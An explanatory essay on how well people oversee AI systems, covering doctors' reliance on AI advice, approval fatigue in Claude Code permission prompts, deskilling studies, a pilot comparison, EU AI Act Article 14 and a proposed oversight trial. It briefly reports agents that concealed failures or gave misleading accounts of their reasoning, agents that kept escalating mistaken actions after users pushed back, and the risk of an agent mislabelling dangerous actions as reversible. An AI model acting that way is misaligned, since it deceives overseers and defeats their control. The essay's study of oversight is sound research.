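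The common advice to check an AI system's sources can fail because sources can mislead too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then looked at an AI assistant's answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

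Doctors also reject good advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found in *First, do NOHARM*, a randomised study of 101 American doctors, that AI help improved the doctors' plans for treating patients. But the doctors often left out the AI's valuable recommendations, and they scored lower than many AI systems working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two other randomised trials in which doctors using a model did not clearly outperform the model by itself. Making doctors more suspicious of AI would therefore not necessarily help their patients, because supervisors add safety only if they correct more harm than they introduce.

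### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before it ran most commands. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click without reading.

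The approval rate is weak evidence by itself. If one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests. The same article reports a much more informative experiment. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and in each session replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, the decline one would expect from the cockpit research.

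Anthropic also ran an automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that the check had let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approvals with the automated check. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with no project of their own to protect, and a programmer might be more careful with an employer's database. But many real users have chosen not to review commands at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Users do look harder at plans, and they reject 39% of those the agent presents for approval.

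Finding a subtle fault in finished work is different from refusing an obviously dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

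People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. When a hidden defect came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, people fixed 12 of 24, compared with 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. This suggests that an obvious mistake makes people more careful only briefly, though the numbers are very small.

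Better displays may not stop people from missing an AI system's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Human review can work well when the reviewer knows the right answer. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can compare the note with what they remember, but a programmer who asked an agent to write unfamiliar code has no such memory to rely on.

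Most of this evidence comes from short exercises. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on overseeing AI for relying heavily on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. People may care less in an experiment than at work, so the results could understate how well they catch mistakes. But the sessions are short, and errors are far more common in most experiments than in practice, which probably makes people look better than they are.

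### Whether people lose the skill to check

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

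The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients before and after differed in several ways that the researchers could only partly adjust for. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

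A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of colonoscopies before they used the software and 30.0% after they stopped. The trial was too small to exclude a modest decline. Because this measure left out smaller polyps, the trial could also have missed a decline limited to tiny growths, which the Polish study could have detected because it counted adenomas of any size.

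A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors kept their detection rate when they worked without the software. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that doctors found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate when working without AI, and suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths. The study did not assign patients to AI at random, so a randomised trial would be needed to test this. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used the software and 36.7% when they did not.

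Beginners who work with AI may never learn to catch its mistakes. In an experiment Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain. The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment doesn't show what people would know after months of work.

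How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Participants who asked it to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, although they had chosen their own approach. Trials in education have also had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about a thousand high-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another, 968 people practised empathetic conversation while an AI system coached them, and improved a lot. Unlike the students, who could let the tutor do the work, they had to do it themselves.

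People would catch fewer mistakes if they lost their skills. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the six beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### The pilot and the AI supervisor

An airline pilot has help that a person checking an AI agent often lacks, but the AI supervisor has some advantages too.

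| | Airline pilot | Person checking an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Qualifies on a particular type of aircraft and retakes tests in a simulator | Often has no training on the agent, which its provider may change at any time |
| Second person | Works beside another pilot | Usually works alone |
| Personal risk | Is aboard the aircraft | May lose little if the harm falls on customers |
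| Information | Has instruments that don't depend on the autopilot | Often relies on the agent's own account |
| Workload | Watches one aircraft | May watch several agents |
| Time to decide | Sometimes has only seconds | Can often wait hours or days |
| Stopping | Cannot stop in flight | Can usually pause the agent |

The difference in information is probably the most important. A pilot who doubts the autopilot can check the altimeter, which shows the height whatever the autopilot is doing. This independence has limits, since the same blocked probes disabled both the autopilot and the speed displays on Air France 447. But an agent, unlike an altimeter, can give a fluent and persuasive explanation for faulty work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their reasoning or concealed failures. A supervisor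 therefore needs some evidence from a source other than the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also point out that the person checking an agent is usually its user. Users want the task finished, and every check delays it. Pilots want to arrive on time too, but they share the consequences if they neglect a check. The workload can also be heavier for users. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when needed. Someone working this way has to remember what each agent was doing before they can judge its next step. The captain of Air France 447 faced a similar problem when he returned to the cockpit in the middle of a stall.

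On the other hand, most of an agent's work doesn't have to take effect immediately. A programmer can leave an agent's code overnight, run more tests and ask a colleague to review it before any customer uses it. A confused supervisor can also pause the agent, whereas a pilot can't pause a plane in flight. These are large advantages, because many of the cockpit failures happened when pilots had too little time to work out what was wrong.

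A company has to design its system to get these advantages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which an agent completed a consequential action faster than anybody could react, or never paused for approval. In 25 of 42 lower-autonomy incidents, the agent continued or escalated its mistaken actions after the user pushed back. A stop control should therefore cut off the agent's access to its tools rather than send it a message asking it to stop. Even then, stopping halfway through some jobs, such as moving a database, can leave the system in a broken state.

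### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or that doctors use in some medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
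- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This is the article's closest equivalent to requiring a second pilot. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

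These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent falls outside Article 14 unless somebody uses it as part of a high-risk system.

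The article describes what overseers must be able to do, but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A company could appoint a trained reviewer, give them an override button and warn them about automation bias, and the reviewer might still miss most of the harmful outputs. The Pakistani doctors had trained in judging AI output critically, and faulty advice still lowered their scores. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

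### Reviewing 200 requests a day

Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, one request in 500 is harmful, and the reviewer catches a third of the harmful ones. Over 250 working days, the agent makes 50,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The reviewer stops about 33 of these and approves about 67. If the reviewer caught 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, they would approve about 86.

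The company could instead ask for approval only when an action is irreversible, such as sending money or deleting a file that has no backup. Suppose ten requests a day are for irreversible actions, and these include 40 of the year's 100 harmful requests. The benefit depends on whether the reviewer pays more attention when there are fewer requests.

| | Review everything, catch a third | Review irreversible actions, catch a third | Review irreversible actions, catch 80% |
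| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to review each day | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Irreversible harmful actions that get through each year | 27 | 27 | 8 |
| Reversible harmful actions that get through each year | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Total that get through | 67 | 87 | 68 |

If the reviewer is no more careful than before, the change saves time but lets 20 more harmful actions through, all of them reversible. If the catch rate rises to 80%, the total number of harmful actions that get through hardly changes, but the number that are irreversible falls from 27 to 8.

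The 80% figure is an assumption, but some improvement is likely. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each of 200 requests a day uses 50 minutes, which would be enough to spend five minutes on each of ten requests. Harmful requests would also be more common, at about one in 62 instead of one in 500, so the reviewer would have more reason to expect one. The testers' results after 50 requests suggest that repetition itself causes much of the problem.

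The arrangement depends on sorting the requests correctly. The agent should not control the sorting rules, because it could then label a dangerous action as reversible. Some harm also comes from a series of steps that each look harmless. The company would still need another way to catch the 60 reversible cases in time to undo them.

### A trial of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Few studies have measured this, since most count the errors people catch in an exercise. A trial that did so would follow people supervising agents in their real jobs and assign them at random to one of four arrangements:

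- no approval of individual actions
- an automated check only
- human approval of every action
- an automated check, plus human approval of irreversible actions.

Assessors who didn't know which arrangement applied would later judge how much harm each agent had done. They would also have to count harm from refusing good actions and the time the reviewers spent. Many programmers already let agents work without approvals, and the trial could reduce the risk of including such a group by limiting its agents to systems with good backups.

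The trial would need about 59,000 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful actions from one in 500 to one in 750, which is the fall a reviewer would achieve by catching a third of them. A hundred agents making 200 requests a day would produce that many in three days. But reviewers differ, and their attention probably declines with time, so the trial should include several hundred reviewers and run for at least six months.

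Very severe harms would still be too rare to count. To learn about those, the researchers could occasionally insert a fake dangerous request that does nothing if the reviewer approves it. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The fakes would have to be rare, because reviewers who expect one every hour would be more alert than they are in ordinary work.

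Comparing the automated check alone with the check plus a human reviewer would show how much the reviewer adds. Anthropic's testers would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053, but they were reviewing every command in a project that wasn't theirs. People who see ten important requests a day in their own company's systems might add much more, but nobody has measured this yet.
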